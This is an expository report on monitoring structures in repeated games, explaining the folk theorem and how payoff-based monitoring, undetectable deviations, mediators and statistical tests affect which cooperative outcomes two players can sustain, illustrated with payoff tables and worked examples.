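# Payoff-based and action-based monitoring in repeated games

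## What do players in a repeated game see, and why does it matter for cooperation?

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game again and again, and each can base her next choice on what she has learnt from earlier rounds. Economists use repeated games to study firms that set prices against each other for years, partners who share the proceeds of joint work, and informal agreements that no court would enforce. The main lesson of the theory is that repetition can make cooperation rational even for selfish players, because anyone who breaks an agreement can expect the others to retaliate later.

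Players can retaliate against a defection only if they find out about it. A firm may know its rivals' prices, or only its own sales. A partner may watch a colleague work, or see only the profit at the end of the year. Game theorists call the rule that determines what each player observes the monitoring structure. Even if payoffs and the players' patience stay the same, changing the monitoring structure can eliminate cooperation that would otherwise last.

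### One round and many

The players repeat a stage game, which consists of a set of players, a finite set of actions for each, and a payoff for each player after every action profile (a combination of one action per player). The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from both *Repeated Games with Complete Information* (Sorin, 1992) and *General properties of long-run supergames* (Renault and Tomala, 2011). Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

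| | Player 2 cooperates (C) | Player 2 defects (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates (C)** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects (D)** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns exactly 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. If they play only once, both therefore defect and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game, that is, the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only her own.

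A strategy in the repeated game specifies what a player does after every possible record of her own past actions and observations. It can have her play a pure action, such as "cooperate", or randomize with a mixed action, such as "cooperate with probability 0.9".

Players care about the whole stream of payoffs, but usually more about the near future. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. If she earns g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, her average payoff is

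(1 − δ)(g₁ + δg₂ + δ²g₃ + …).

The factor 1 − δ keeps the result on the same scale as stage-game payoffs, so a payoff of 3 in every round is worth 3. One can interpret δ as the players' patience or as the probability of another round. Under the second interpretation, the players expect 1/(1 − δ) rounds in total.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, what players see affects cooperation only if they don't know in advance which round is the last. If they do know, neither can be punished later for defecting in the final round, so both defect. Since that happens whatever they do in the round before, both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Renault and Tomala prove that no monitoring structure can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed, known number of rounds.

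### Which payoffs are within reach

A combination of payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it as a weighted average of the cells of the table. If very patient players take turns defecting, one in odd rounds and the other in even rounds, they earn about 2 each, halfway between (4, 0) and (0, 4). In the example, the feasible set is the four-sided figure with corners (3, 3), (0, 4), (1, 1) and (4, 0).

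Some feasible payoffs are too low for a player to accept. Her minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold her when she responds as well as possible:

minmax payoff of player i = min over the others' mixed actions of (max over i's actions of i's payoff).

If the other player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates with probability p, the best response is to defect, which yields 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p. This is lowest at p = 0, so the minmax payoff is 1. No equilibrium can give a player less, because she could secure at least 1 by defecting in every round. Game theorists call payoffs at or above the minmax level individually rational. In this game, the payoffs that are both feasible and individually rational form the quadrilateral with corners (1, 1), (1, 11/3), (3, 3) and (11/3, 1).

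### The folk theorem when players see actions

Under action monitoring, which most of the literature calls perfect monitoring, every player sees after each round what every other player did. By the folk theorem, each feasible, individually rational combination of payoffs can then be reached in some equilibrium if the players are patient enough. It is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew the result long before anyone published it. Robert Aumann wrote that "its authorship is obscure".

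In the proof, the players agree on a path, a fixed schedule of action profiles whose average payoff is the target. They follow it until some player deviates, and then the others hold her to her minmax payoff forever. A player who cares only about her long-run average payoff gains nothing by deviating, because one good round doesn't affect that average and she gets at most her minmax payoff in every later round.

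With discounting, the one good round counts, and the future has to outweigh it. Take an agreement that pays a player v in every round. Let b be the most she can earn in the round in which she breaks it, and m her minmax payoff. She keeps the agreement if

v ≥ (1 − δ)b + δm, which is the same as δ ≥ (b − v)/(b − m).

For mutual cooperation in the example, v = 3, b = 4 and m = 1, so the threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3. The strategy behind this calculation is grim trigger, which is to cooperate until anyone defects and then defect forever. Obara (1999), in *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, writes the same condition as M/(1 + M), where M is the gain from defecting against a cooperator after rescaling the payoffs so that mutual cooperation yields 1 and mutual defection 0. Here M = 1/2, which again gives 1/3.

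When δ is below 1/3, no scheme can sustain cooperation. Each act of cooperation in this table costs the cooperator 1 and gives the other player 3. A player will bear that cost only if the other player's cooperation, starting next round, makes up for it, so her own discounted cooperation can be at most 3δ times the most she can receive. When 3δ is below 1, each player's cooperation would have to be smaller than the other's, so neither cooperates at all. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, describe the same jump in a prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, where the players defect in every round if δ is below 1/2 and many other equilibria appear at 1/2.

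This proof has a gap, because punishing forever may hurt the punishers, who would then rather forgive. In the prisoner's dilemma the threat is credible because the punishment, mutual defection, is an equilibrium of the stage game, but in other games it may not be. Fudenberg and Maskin close the gap for two players by having both minmax each other for a limited number of rounds and then return to the agreed path, with any deviation restarting the punishment. With three or more players, they reward those who took part in the punishment, which works as long as the set of feasible, individually rational payoffs is rich enough to reward one player without rewarding another.

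In every version, the proof depends heavily on what the players see. When a player leaves the equilibrium path, the others have to notice it together and know who it was.

### Signals in place of actions

The general model drops the assumption that players see everything and gives each player a signal instead. A monitoring structure consists of a set of possible signals for each player and a function f that maps each action profile a to a probability distribution f(a) over combinations of signals. In each round, the players choose actions a, signals are drawn from f(a), and each player learns only her own signal. She receives her payoff but observes it only if her signal reveals it.

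The most important monitoring structures are special cases of this function. The last column is written from the point of view of a player who has just cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Monitoring structure | What a player receives after each round | What a cooperator learns about the other player |
|---|---|---|
| Action monitoring | The whole action profile | His action |
| Own payoff, exact | Her own payoff | His action, since she earns 3 if he cooperated and 0 if he defected |
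| Everyone's payoffs, exact | The full list of payoffs | His action |
| Public outcome | A result that all players see alike, such as a price | In general only a change in the odds |
| Private signals | An observation of her own, such as her sales | A change in the odds, with no certainty about what he saw |
| No signal | Nothing | Nothing |

In this small game, seeing an exact payoff is as informative as seeing the action. The two differ only in games where different actions by others can leave a player with the same payoff. Renault and Tomala give an example in which three players each vote for A or B. A player who is alone in her choice receives one euro, and the others receive nothing. After each vote, everyone learns which alternative won the majority. A player who voted A and learns that A won knows that she earned nothing, but she does not know whether one of the others voted B or,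 if so, which one.

This example satisfies their definition of observable payoffs. Payoffs are observable to player i if she can compute her current payoff from her own action and her own signal; in symbols, gᵢ(a) = hᵢ(aᵢ, uᵢ) for some function hᵢ, where aᵢ is her action and uᵢ her signal. She doesn't need to be told her payoff, as long as two situations that give her different payoffs never look the same to her. In the voting game, a player who remembers her vote learns exactly as much from the announced majority as she would from her own payoff. She would learn more from seeing everyone's payoffs. If one player won the euro, the other two voted alike and against her, and if nobody did, the vote was unanimous, so each player could work out all the votes from the list of payoffs and her own vote. Payoff monitoring also occurs in games on networks. *Communication in Repeated Network Games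 with Imperfect Monitoring* (Laclau, 2012) studies players whose payoffs depend on their neighbours' actions, and who see their payoff each round but not the actions that produced it.

### Exact payoffs and noisy ones

So far an observed payoff has been a fixed function of what everybody did. Much of economics works with payoffs of another sort, in which luck intervenes. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, set out the usual model: after the players act, chance draws a public signal y with probability π(y | a), and player i receives a realised payoff r(aᵢ, y) that depends on her own action and on y alone. What she would earn on average from the profile a is then

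gᵢ(a) = sum over y of π(y | a) · r(aᵢ, y).

The other players affect her only by shifting the odds of the signal. Obara makes the same assumption for private signals.

*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) considers two firms that either hold back output (cooperate) or do not (defect), and that see only whether the market price is high or low. The price is high with probability 9/10 if both cooperate, 8/10 if exactly one defects, and 1/10 if both defect. For average payoffs to match the prisoner's dilemma above, a cooperator must earn 6 when the price is high and lose 24 when it is low. This averages 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 24 = 3 against another cooperator and 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 24 = 0 against a defector. A defector must earn 34/7 at a high price and 4/7 at a low one, which averages 4 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector.

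The table of average payoffs is the same as before, but the cooperator can no longer infer the other firm's action from her earnings. When she loses 24, she learns only that the price was low, which she already knew. A low price has probability 1/10 if the other firm cooperated and 2/10 if it defected, so if she had thought both equally likely beforehand, she should now put the probability of defection at 2/3. In models of this kind, seeing her realised payoff gives her the same information as seeing the price. She does not observe her average payoff gᵢ(a), which is the quantity in Renault and Tomala's definition.

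The equivalence assumes that players know the payoff function. In Fudenberg and Yamamoto's model, an unknown state of the world influences payoffs, and a player can learn something about the state from her realised payoff that she could not learn from the signal.

Changing only what players see can change how much they cooperate. Cavounidis and colleagues require an equilibrium's strategies to remain optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors at once, so that players don't need to know δ exactly. Under action monitoring, a version of the folk theorem holds even with this strict requirement. With a noisy public signal and no public lottery to coordinate on, players can in general use only pure action profiles or equilibria of the stage game. When each player instead has a private signal, and the signals are independent of each other given the actions, players in the prisoner's dilemma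 defect in every round. These differences come entirely from what the players can see, although private signals harm cooperation less under the ordinary notion of equilibrium.

### Seeing an action does not reveal a strategy

Even under action monitoring, a player who sees "defect" does not see whether the other player chose it outright or drew it from an agreed lottery.

Along the agreed path this hardly matters, because the players don't need to randomize. Instead of defecting with probability 1/10, they can agree to defect in every tenth round, which makes any departure from the schedule obvious. Sorin remarks that the proof requires the players to agree on a definite sequence of actions, rather than a probability distribution over sequences.

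Punishment is harder to turn into a fixed schedule of actions, because the harshest punishment is often a mixed action. For example, if the player being punished earns 1 when she matches the punisher's choice of heads or tails and 0 otherwise, she earns 1 every time against a predictable punisher but averages only 1/2 against one who randomizes evenly. The punisher may secretly favour the action he prefers. Fudenberg and Maskin assume that the other players can catch him only if he plays an action outside the mixture. They remove his reason to cheat by adjusting his payoffs after the punishment so that every action in the mixture leaves him equally well off.

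A recent alternative is to test for cheating. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) let players agree on mixed actions, observe each other's realised actions, and punish once the record looks statistically inconsistent with the agreement. They call this setting imperfect monitoring, but this report follows the field's usual vocabulary and calls it action monitoring, since the players see every action. Even so, a player can't be sure from those actions whether a partner kept to the agreed probabilities. Suppose two players have agreed to defect with probability 1/10 in each round, and one of them punishes after seeing three or more defections in ten rounds. An honest partner will produce such a record about 7 times in 100, which is a false alarm, or Type I error. A stricter standard of proof would reduce false alarms but let more real cheating through. Tests are therefore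 useful even where players see actions, although they matter far more where players see only noisy results.

### Where the proof breaks down

Without action monitoring, the proof of the folk theorem can fail in several ways. Renault and Tomala count five:

1. The others may fail to notice a deviation at all, as in the prisoner's dilemma without signals, where (1, 1) is the only equilibrium payoff.
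2. It is not obvious which deviations count as detectable, because a player may have to take the agreed action in order to learn something that she must later report correctly.
3. Some players may detect a deviation while others do not, as happens when the members of a network see only their neighbours.
4. Everyone may know that somebody deviated without knowing who.
5. Signals may allow the punishers to coordinate their lotteries in a way that the punished player cannot predict, and so to push her below the minmax payoff defined above.

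Unlike the others, the last item makes punishment stronger. Renault and Tomala illustrate this with a three-player game in which two players punish the third. The punishers can hold her to a payoff of 0 at best if they draw their actions independently, but to −1/2 if they can draw jointly, choosing one matched pair of actions half of the time and another pair the other half. The set of payoffs that patient players can reach may therefore grow in one direction while it shrinks in another.

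Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, proves that when players can watch and talk to only their neighbours, a folk theorem holds if and only if the network is 2-connected, meaning that no single player's removal would split it. Otherwise, all news from one part of the network would have to pass through one player, who could suppress reports of her own misconduct.

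With two players, several of these difficulties disappear. A player who detects a deviation and did not deviate herself knows that the other player did. There is no third player who might remain uninformed, and the punisher does not need to coordinate with anyone. It still matters whether a deviation affects the other player's signal and what a player learns by keeping to the agreement. These questions are hard enough that in 2011 Renault and Tomala still described finding a general formula for the equilibrium payoffs as an open problem, even for two players.

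## What can a player infer about others from her own payoff?

A player who knows the payoff table but sees only her own payoff can rule out every action of the other player that, given her own action, would have produced a different payoff. She cannot tell the remaining actions apart. If player 1 plays a, she cannot distinguish player 2's actions c and d when g₁(a, c) = g₁(a, d). How much she learns therefore depends on her own action.

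In the prisoner's dilemma, it makes no difference whether a player observes the other's action or only her own exact payoff, since the payoff reveals the action. The same is true of every two-player game without ties. A tie occurs when one of a player's actions earns her the same payoff against two different actions of the other player. Ties are common in practice because people often choose arrangements that insulate them from what others do. A landlord who charges a fixed rent earns the same however hard the tenant works the land. If she takes a share of the harvest instead, she can learn something about his effort from her income.

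### Checking on a partner by experiment

Ehud Lehrer's *Two-Player Repeated Games with Nonobservable Actions and Observable Payoffs* (1992) studies games in which each player learns her own payoff after every round. In the following example, each player has one action whose payoff reveals what the other player did and one whose payoff does not. Player 1's payoff again comes first.

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
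|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays U** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

U and L are safe actions, which pay 1 whatever the other player does. D and R are risky, and pay 2 against a safe action and 0 against a risky one. When player 2 plays L, he learns nothing about player 1's action. When he plays R, he earns 2 if she played U and 0 if she played D, so he knows what she did. Likewise, player 1 learns player 2's action only when she plays D.

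If the two players agree to play safe in every round, player 1 can switch to D and earn 2 while player 2 goes on earning 1 without noticing. To check on her, player 2 has to play R now and then, at times she can't predict, because otherwise she could return to U for just those rounds.

In this game, the action a player uses to check on his partner is also the one he is tempted to play. Against a partner who plays safe, R gives player 2 a payoff of 2 instead of 1, so he would happily "check" in every round. The agreement therefore has to limit checks too, for example to one round in 20, with each player choosing the rounds separately at random. If player 2 then switches to R for good, he averages 1.9 per round instead of about 1.05 until player 1 catches him. She sees his action only when she plays D herself, so she needs about 40 rounds to make two checks. An honest partner would play R in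 both checks only once in 400 times, so two zeros in a row are strong evidence against him.

His cheating in those 40 rounds hurts her very little. While she plays U, she earns 1 whether he plays L or R, so she cannot tell from her payoff which he chose, but the choice doesn't affect her in those rounds. The players also have little reason to make this agreement. They could alternate between (U, R) and (D, L) and average 1.5 each. Both profiles are Nash equilibria of the stage game, so neither player would need to monitor the other.

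### When a deviation leaves no trace

A player can detect a deviation by experimenting only if one of her own actions would reveal it. Lehrer makes this precise with two relations between actions. In the simplest case, with deterministic signals, Renault and Tomala state them as follows for a player i who is supposed to play a and considers playing b.

- The actions a and b are *equivalent* if every other player receives the same signal whether i plays a or b, and this holds for everything the others might do.
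- The action b is *more informative* than a if, whenever i could tell two actions of the others apart by playing a, she could also tell them apart by playing b. Despite the name, b may be exactly as informative as a.

A switch from a to b is an undetectable deviation if b is both equivalent to a and more informative than a.

Two actions are equivalent only if they look the same whatever the others do, including when they occasionally experiment. In the game of safe and risky actions, U and D look the same to player 2 while he plays L, but they are not equivalent, because he could tell them apart by playing R. If each player sees only her own exact payoff, two actions of player 1 are equivalent exactly when player 2's payoff is the same under both, whatever he plays.

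A player with an undetectable deviation can use it forever. Whenever her strategy calls for *a*, she plays *b*, infers from what she sees what she would have seen had she played *a*, and continues as if she had seen that. Hillas and Liu (1995), in *Repeated Games with Partial Monitoring*, prove that the other player's entire sequence of observations then has the same probabilities as if she had followed her strategy. He cannot respond to the deviation, so if *b* also gives her a higher payoff than *a*, she cannot play *a* in any equilibrium.

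### Questions that only an informed player can answer

Hillas and Liu explain how a deviation can be detected even if it is equivalent to the prescribed action, meaning that it does not change the other player's signal. Suppose that player 1 sees player 2's move if she plays s but not if she plays t, and that player 2 cannot tell s from t by his own signal. He can still check later whether she saw his move. The players agree that in some future round she will take one of two actions, which he can tell apart, depending on whether he played c or d. If she played t, she has to guess which one to take. The method works only if her actions can affect his signals somewhere in the game, because otherwise she has no way to show him what she saw.

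Renault and Tomala trace this observation to Lehrer's *Lower equilibrium payoffs in two-player repeated games with non-observable actions* (1989) and illustrate it with a prisoner's dilemma in which player 1 observes nothing. If player 2 cooperates, he observes player 1's move, but if he defects, he receives the same signal whatever she did. Defecting raises his payoff by 1 in every round and player 1 cannot detect it, so cooperation seems impossible to sustain.

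A mediator solves this problem. He is a neutral go-between who privately recommends an action to each player before each round and collects a private report from each afterwards. He always recommends that player 2 cooperate. In round t, he recommends that player 1 defect with probability 1/√t and cooperate otherwise, without telling player 2 which. Player 2 then has to report what player 1 did. If his report does not match the recommendation, the mediator tells both players to defect forever.

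Player 1 can't gain by disobeying, since player 2 sees her move and reports it. If player 2 defects, he does not see her move and must guess. His best guess is that she cooperated, which is wrong with probability 1/√t. Over T rounds, the chance that he gets away with more than z defections is at most

(1 − 1/√T)^z ≤ e^(−z/√T).

Each defection he gets away with earns him at most 1 more than the 3 he would have had, and he never earns more than 4 in a round. His average payoff is therefore at most 3 + z/T + 4e^(−z/√T) for any z. Renault and Tomala choose z = T^(3/4), so both extra terms go to zero as T grows. The bound is about 3.1 for 10,000 rounds and about 3.03 for a million.

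The probability of a question, 1/√t, has to fall over time because player 2 earns nothing in a round where player 1 defects on instruction. This happens about 200 times in the first 10,000 rounds, or 2% of the time, and the share keeps falling, so long-run payoffs approach (3, 3). But the probability must not fall too quickly. If it were 1/t, player 2 could defect throughout the last third of a long game and escape detection two times in three, which would be worth the risk.

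Without the mediator, patient players can reach only the payoff (1, 1). Player 1 learns nothing from the game, so her behaviour cannot depend on what player 2 does or knows. Player 2 therefore has no reason to cooperate, and player 1 has no reason to cooperate with someone who defects.

The example is not a case of payoff monitoring, because player 2 does not observe his payoff when he defects. He earns 4 or 1 depending on player 1's move, but he receives the same signal either way. The mediator can induce him to cooperate because he learns her move only when he cooperates. If he always saw his payoff, he would also learn her move after defecting. He could then defect without being detected, and even the mediator could not induce him to cooperate.

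*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2009) describes the same device in a restaurant. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. Sometimes she secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Unless Bob counts, he doesn't know which report will earn his wage.

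A second example from Rahman quantifies the incentive to monitor. Robinson can monitor Friday, which costs him 1, or rest and learn nothing. A principal secretly tells Friday to work with probability μ and to shirk otherwise, then asks Robinson what he saw. Robinson receives 1/μ for correctly reporting work and 1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting shirking. If he monitors and tells the truth, he earns 2 on average. If he rests, he earns 1 on average whichever report he makes, so the difference just covers the cost of monitoring. If the principal tells Friday to shirk one time in ten, the reward for correctly reporting it is 10, and the reward must be larger when the instruction is rarer. In the mediator's scheme, all future cooperation is at stake instead of a payment.

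### Why an undetectable deviation cannot hurt a player who sees her payoff

The restaurant has both safeguards because Ann doesn't know how much she has lost until someone counts. When payoffs are observable, every player can compute her own payoff from her action and her signal, so an undetectable deviation never changes anyone else's payoff.

To prove this, suppose player i switches from a to an equivalent action b while the other players' actions, whatever they are, stay the same. By equivalence, every other player j receives the same signal as before. Her payoff depends only on her action and her signal, so it is also unchanged.

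An undetectable deviation therefore cannot be profitable at a strongly efficient action profile. At such a profile, no player can get a higher payoff without another getting a lower one, even if players mix or alternate between profiles. If player i could gain from an undetectable deviation there, she would be better off and everyone else exactly as well off, which contradicts strong efficiency.

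Weak efficiency, which requires only that no alternative makes *every* player better off, would not be enough. Suppose player 2 always earns 1, while player 1 earns 1 from action X and 2 from action Y. X is weakly efficient because switching to Y would not make player 2 better off. But player 1 would gain by switching, and player 2 could not detect it from her own payoff.

If a player gains by deviating from a strongly efficient profile, somebody else must lose in the same round. When players observe their payoffs exactly, the loser sees at once that her payoff is too low, without experiments or later questions. This also holds when the players rotate among several profiles to reach a strongly efficient average, because each profile in the rotation must then be strongly efficient. Experiments and questions still matter for other agreements, such as a punishment that deliberately leaves everybody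 worse off.

The table applies the two relations to the games discussed so far.

| Game and deviation | Equivalent? | At least as informative? | Loss to the other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, exact payoffs: C to D | No | Yes | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, no signals: C to D | Yes | Yes, since neither action reveals anything | 3 |
| Safe and risky actions: player 1 from U to D | No, because player 2 can find out by playing R | Yes | 0 if he plays L, 2 if he plays R |
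| Mediator example: player 2 from C to D | Yes | No | 3 |

The deviation is undetectable only in the prisoner's dilemma without signals, where it lowers the other player's payoff by 3 in every round. She cannot notice the loss because nothing she observes depends on her payoff. In the mediator example, player 1 also cannot detect her loss of 3, and only the question put to player 2 protects her.

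### When luck affects payoffs

If payoffs are noisy, a deviation may change only the odds of a signal. Hillas and Liu extend the equivalence and informativeness relations to this case. Two actions are equivalent if, whatever the other player does, his signal has the same probabilities under both. One action is more informative than another if a player could reproduce what she would have observed under the second by adding randomness to what she observes under the first. Players need statistics to detect changes in the odds, but the definitions don't depend on the method they use.

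Players now also have to consider deviations that mix several actions, because a mixture can imitate an action that none of its component actions resembles. In an example from Rahman, everyone sees a signal, x or y. Player 2's action L always produces x, and M always produces y. R produces x half the time if player 1 plays U, and a third of the time if she plays D. To imitate R by mixing L and M, player 2 would have to play L half the time against U but a third of the time against D. He doesn't know which she will choose, so no single mixture imitates R in both cases, and player 1 can detect the deviation by varying her action and keeping separate records for U and D.

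The result about harmless deviations also holds for averages, so a deviation that doesn't change the probabilities of another player's signals doesn't change her average payoff. If S is the difference between a player's best and worst realised payoffs given her action, a deviation that lowers her average payoff by h must shift at least h/S of the probability from some signals to others. In the earlier example of two firms and a noisy price, a cooperator earns 6 or loses 24, so S is 30. The other firm's defection lowers her average payoff by 3 and the probability of a high price by 3/30, from 9/10 to 8/10. If S were 3,000, a defection could lower her average payoff by the same 3 while shifting only 1/1,000 of the probability. When players see their payoffs, a harmful deviation always changes the probabilities of the harmed player's signals, but the change may take a very long time to detect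 if the harm consists of rare disasters.

Chan and Zhang (2016), in *Approximate efficiency in repeated games with side-payments and correlated signals*, extend the same logic to any number of players with noisy payoffs. Earlier results typically assumed that every deviation changes the odds of the others' signals in a way that no mixture of deviations can hide. Chan and Zhang point out that this can fail under ordinary economic assumptions, for example when firms cut prices secretly and each sees only its own demand. They assume instead that every deviation from the efficient profile lowers the players' total payoff. An undetectable deviation does not change the others' average payoffs, so the deviator bears the whole loss and has no reason to deviate.

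Making each player's future payoff rise and fall with what the others earn now deters the remaining deviations. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector would then gain 1 today and lose 3 later. In this way, patient players who can talk and pay each other can get as close as they like to the efficient total payoff. Chan and Zhang call the assumption that players observe their own payoffs crucial, since a player cannot report a loss she has not seen.

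Two players need even less information in *What you get is what you see* (Ashkenazi-Golan and Lehrer, 2019). They see their own payoffs only some of the time, yet if they are patient and can communicate at a cost, they can reach any strictly efficient payoff in equilibrium. With more players, detecting a deviation may not be enough to punish it properly. In *Nash equilibria of repeated games with observable payoff vectors* (Tomala, 1999), every player sees everyone's payoffs and can detect any profitable deviation, but may still not know who deviated.

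## Which outcomes can two players sustain when each sees only her own payoff?

Two players cannot sustain an agreement if one of them can profitably deviate without being detected. Lehrer's 1992 paper on observable payoffs shows that payoff monitoring adds no other obstacle to those in the folk theorem when the two players care only about their long-run average payoffs and do not discount the future. The result assumes that payoffs depend only on the players' actions, with no randomness, and that each player sees at least her own payoff after every round.

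### The sets C and D

Let p be a mixed action of player 1 and q a mixed action of player 2. The pair (p, q) belongs to the set D if neither player has a profitable undetectable deviation from it. For player 1, this means that

g₁(a, q) ≥ g₁(b, q)

for every action a that she uses in p, and every action b that is equivalent to a and at least as informative. The condition for player 2 is the same with the roles reversed. The set C has a stricter condition, in which b only has to be equivalent to a. Every pair in C is therefore also in D.

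Which set matters depends on whether both players can learn something about each other.

- If each player has at least one action whose payoff tells her something about the other's action, the players can sustain exactly those individually rational payoffs that are weighted averages of payoffs from pairs in D.
- If one player's signals never reveal anything, C takes the place of D.

Under action monitoring, no two different actions are equivalent, so D contains every pair. The weighted averages then include all feasible payoffs, and the theorem reduces to the folk theorem.

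### A game in which half the triangle disappears

In the following game, P stands for "punish". Whoever plays it, both players earn 0.

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R | Player 2 plays P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays U** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays P** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Either player can hold the other to 0 by playing P, and neither can earn less than 0, so both minmax payoffs are 0. The feasible payoffs form the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and all of them are individually rational. Under action monitoring, patient players can sustain the whole triangle.

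To find D under payoff monitoring, we start with player 2. L and R are equivalent because each gives player 1 a payoff of 1 if she plays U and 0 if she plays P. R is also at least as informative as L, because L always gives player 2 a payoff of 0, while R gives him 1 against U and 0 against P. He can therefore replace L with R without player 1 noticing, and he gains whenever she plays U. He cannot replace P in the same way, because when player 1 plays U, she earns 0 against P and 1 against L or R.

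Player 1 has no undetectable deviation, because player 2 can tell U from P by playing R. D therefore consists of the pairs in which player 2 never plays L and those in which player 1 always plays P. In the first group, both players earn 1 when the outcome is (U, R) and 0 otherwise. In the second group, both earn 0. The players' payoffs are equal in both groups, and so are their averages, which leaves only the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The players can reach any point on it by dividing the rounds between (U, R) and (P, P), which are both Nash equilibria of the stage game.

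If they aimed instead for (1, 1/2), player 2 would have to play L in every other round. But he would instead play R in every round and earn 1. Player 1 would still earn 1, so she would have no evidence that he had deviated.

### Efficient payoffs survive

The payoff (1, 0) in this game is weakly efficient because no outcome gives player 1 more than 1, but (1, 1) is better for player 2 and no worse for player 1. Payoff monitoring can rule out only payoffs like this, where one player could gain without the other losing. At a strongly efficient pair of actions, neither player can gain by switching to an equivalent action, because the switch would not change the other player's payoff. The action pairs that produce a strongly efficient average payoff therefore all belong to C and D, so two patient players can sustain every strongly efficient, individually rational payoff under payoff monitoring,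 as they can under action monitoring.

### Asking a player what he should have learned

Now suppose player 1 has another action, V, with the same payoffs as U except that player 2 loses 1 if he plays L.

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R | Player 2 plays P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays U** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays V** | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays P** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

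Player 1 still cannot tell L from R by her payoff. But playing L now lets player 2 learn whether player 1 played U or V, while playing R does not. R is therefore no longer at least as informative as L, so (U, L) belongs to D, and the players can sustain the whole triangle again.

To hold player 2 to an agreement that pays (1, 1/2), player 1 has to test his knowledge. One way is to divide the game into blocks in which player 2 should play L in 1,024 rounds and R in another 1,024. Player 1 secretly picks one of the L rounds at random, plays V in that round, and plays U in the rest. If player 2 keeps to the agreement, he loses 1 in the round she picked and so knows which one it was. He then has to name it in ten extra rounds, enough to distinguish 1,024 possibilities, by playing R for "yes" or P for "no" in each. Player 1 plays U in these rounds so that she can tell his answer from her payoff.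 If he names the wrong round, she plays P forever.

If player 2 plays R all the time, he has to guess the V round, and he is right once in 1,024 blocks on average. If he cheats in only 102 of the L rounds, he misses the V round about one time in ten and then has to guess among 102 candidates. His chance of getting through 50 blocks this way is about 1 in 180. Cheating in a single L round is safe, because he can find the V round by elimination, but it earns him only 1 per block.

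These tests lower the players' average payoffs, because both players earn nothing in a round in which he answers "no", and he loses 1 in the V round. The ten extra rounds make up about 0.5% of the block, so the players get close to (1, 1/2) but do not quite reach it. To reach it in the long run, they have to lengthen the blocks. A block with about a million L rounds needs only 20 answers, so the share of rounds used for tests shrinks towards zero as the blocks grow.

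Longer blocks also make cheating more tempting. In a block with a million L rounds, player 2 can gain a million by playing R. A punishment of 10,000 rounds would lower his payoff by 1/2 per round, or 5,000 in total, which is far too little to deter him. No fixed punishment length is enough for all blocks, so the simplest solution is to punish forever.

A permanent punishment must not fall on an honest player. In this scheme it never does, because player 2 always knows the answer if he has played L. But when an agreement calls for mixed actions, the players need statistical tests, which can raise false alarms. If 1% of blocks produced a false alarm, two honest players would have only a 37% chance of completing 100 blocks without one, and eventually one would wrongly punish the other. The players therefore need tests whose error rates fall fast enough from block to block to keep the chance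 of ever making a mistake small.

Player 1 gains nothing from this effort, since she earns 1 whether player 2 plays L or R. Like the folk theorem, Lehrer's theorem is about which payoffs the players could sustain, including many that they would have little reason to choose.

### When one player cannot learn anything

The test works because player 2 can answer, and he can answer only because P lowers player 1's payoff. Suppose he no longer has the action P.

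| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays U** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 plays V** | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 plays P** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Player 1's payoff now depends only on her own action. This always holds when payoffs are observable and a player's signals never reveal anything, because she would learn something from any effect of the other player's action on her payoff. Player 2 still learns whether she played U or V when he plays L, but he can't show her that he knows. The theorem needs C for this case. The pair (U, L) is in D but not in C, because R is equivalent to L and gives player 2 a higher payoff.

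Player 1 can secure 1 by playing U, so her minmax payoff is 1, and the individually rational payoffs lie between (1, 0) and (1, 1). The players can sustain all of these payoffs under action monitoring, but only (1, 1) under payoff monitoring. In every game of this kind, player 1 plays only actions that give her the highest payoff, and player 2 does as well as he can against them.

A mediator would help, because player 2 could report to him instead. Renault and Tomala prove that with a mediator, two patient players can sustain every individually rational payoff that is robust to undetectable deviations, whether or not both can learn from their signals. This restores every payoff between (1, 0) and (1, 1). The threat that sustains these payoffs is not very credible, though. If player 2 fails a test, the mediator tells player 1 to play P, which gives her a payoff of 0 when she could get 1. This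 is consistent with a Nash equilibrium only because she never has to carry out the threat.

| Version of the game | Action monitoring | Payoff monitoring | Payoff monitoring with a mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without V | Whole triangle | Diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | The same diagonal |
| With V | Whole triangle | Whole triangle | Whole triangle |
| With V, and player 2 cannot play P | From (1, 0) to (1, 1) | Only (1, 1) | From (1, 0) to (1, 1) |

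### Four ways to measure a long-run gain

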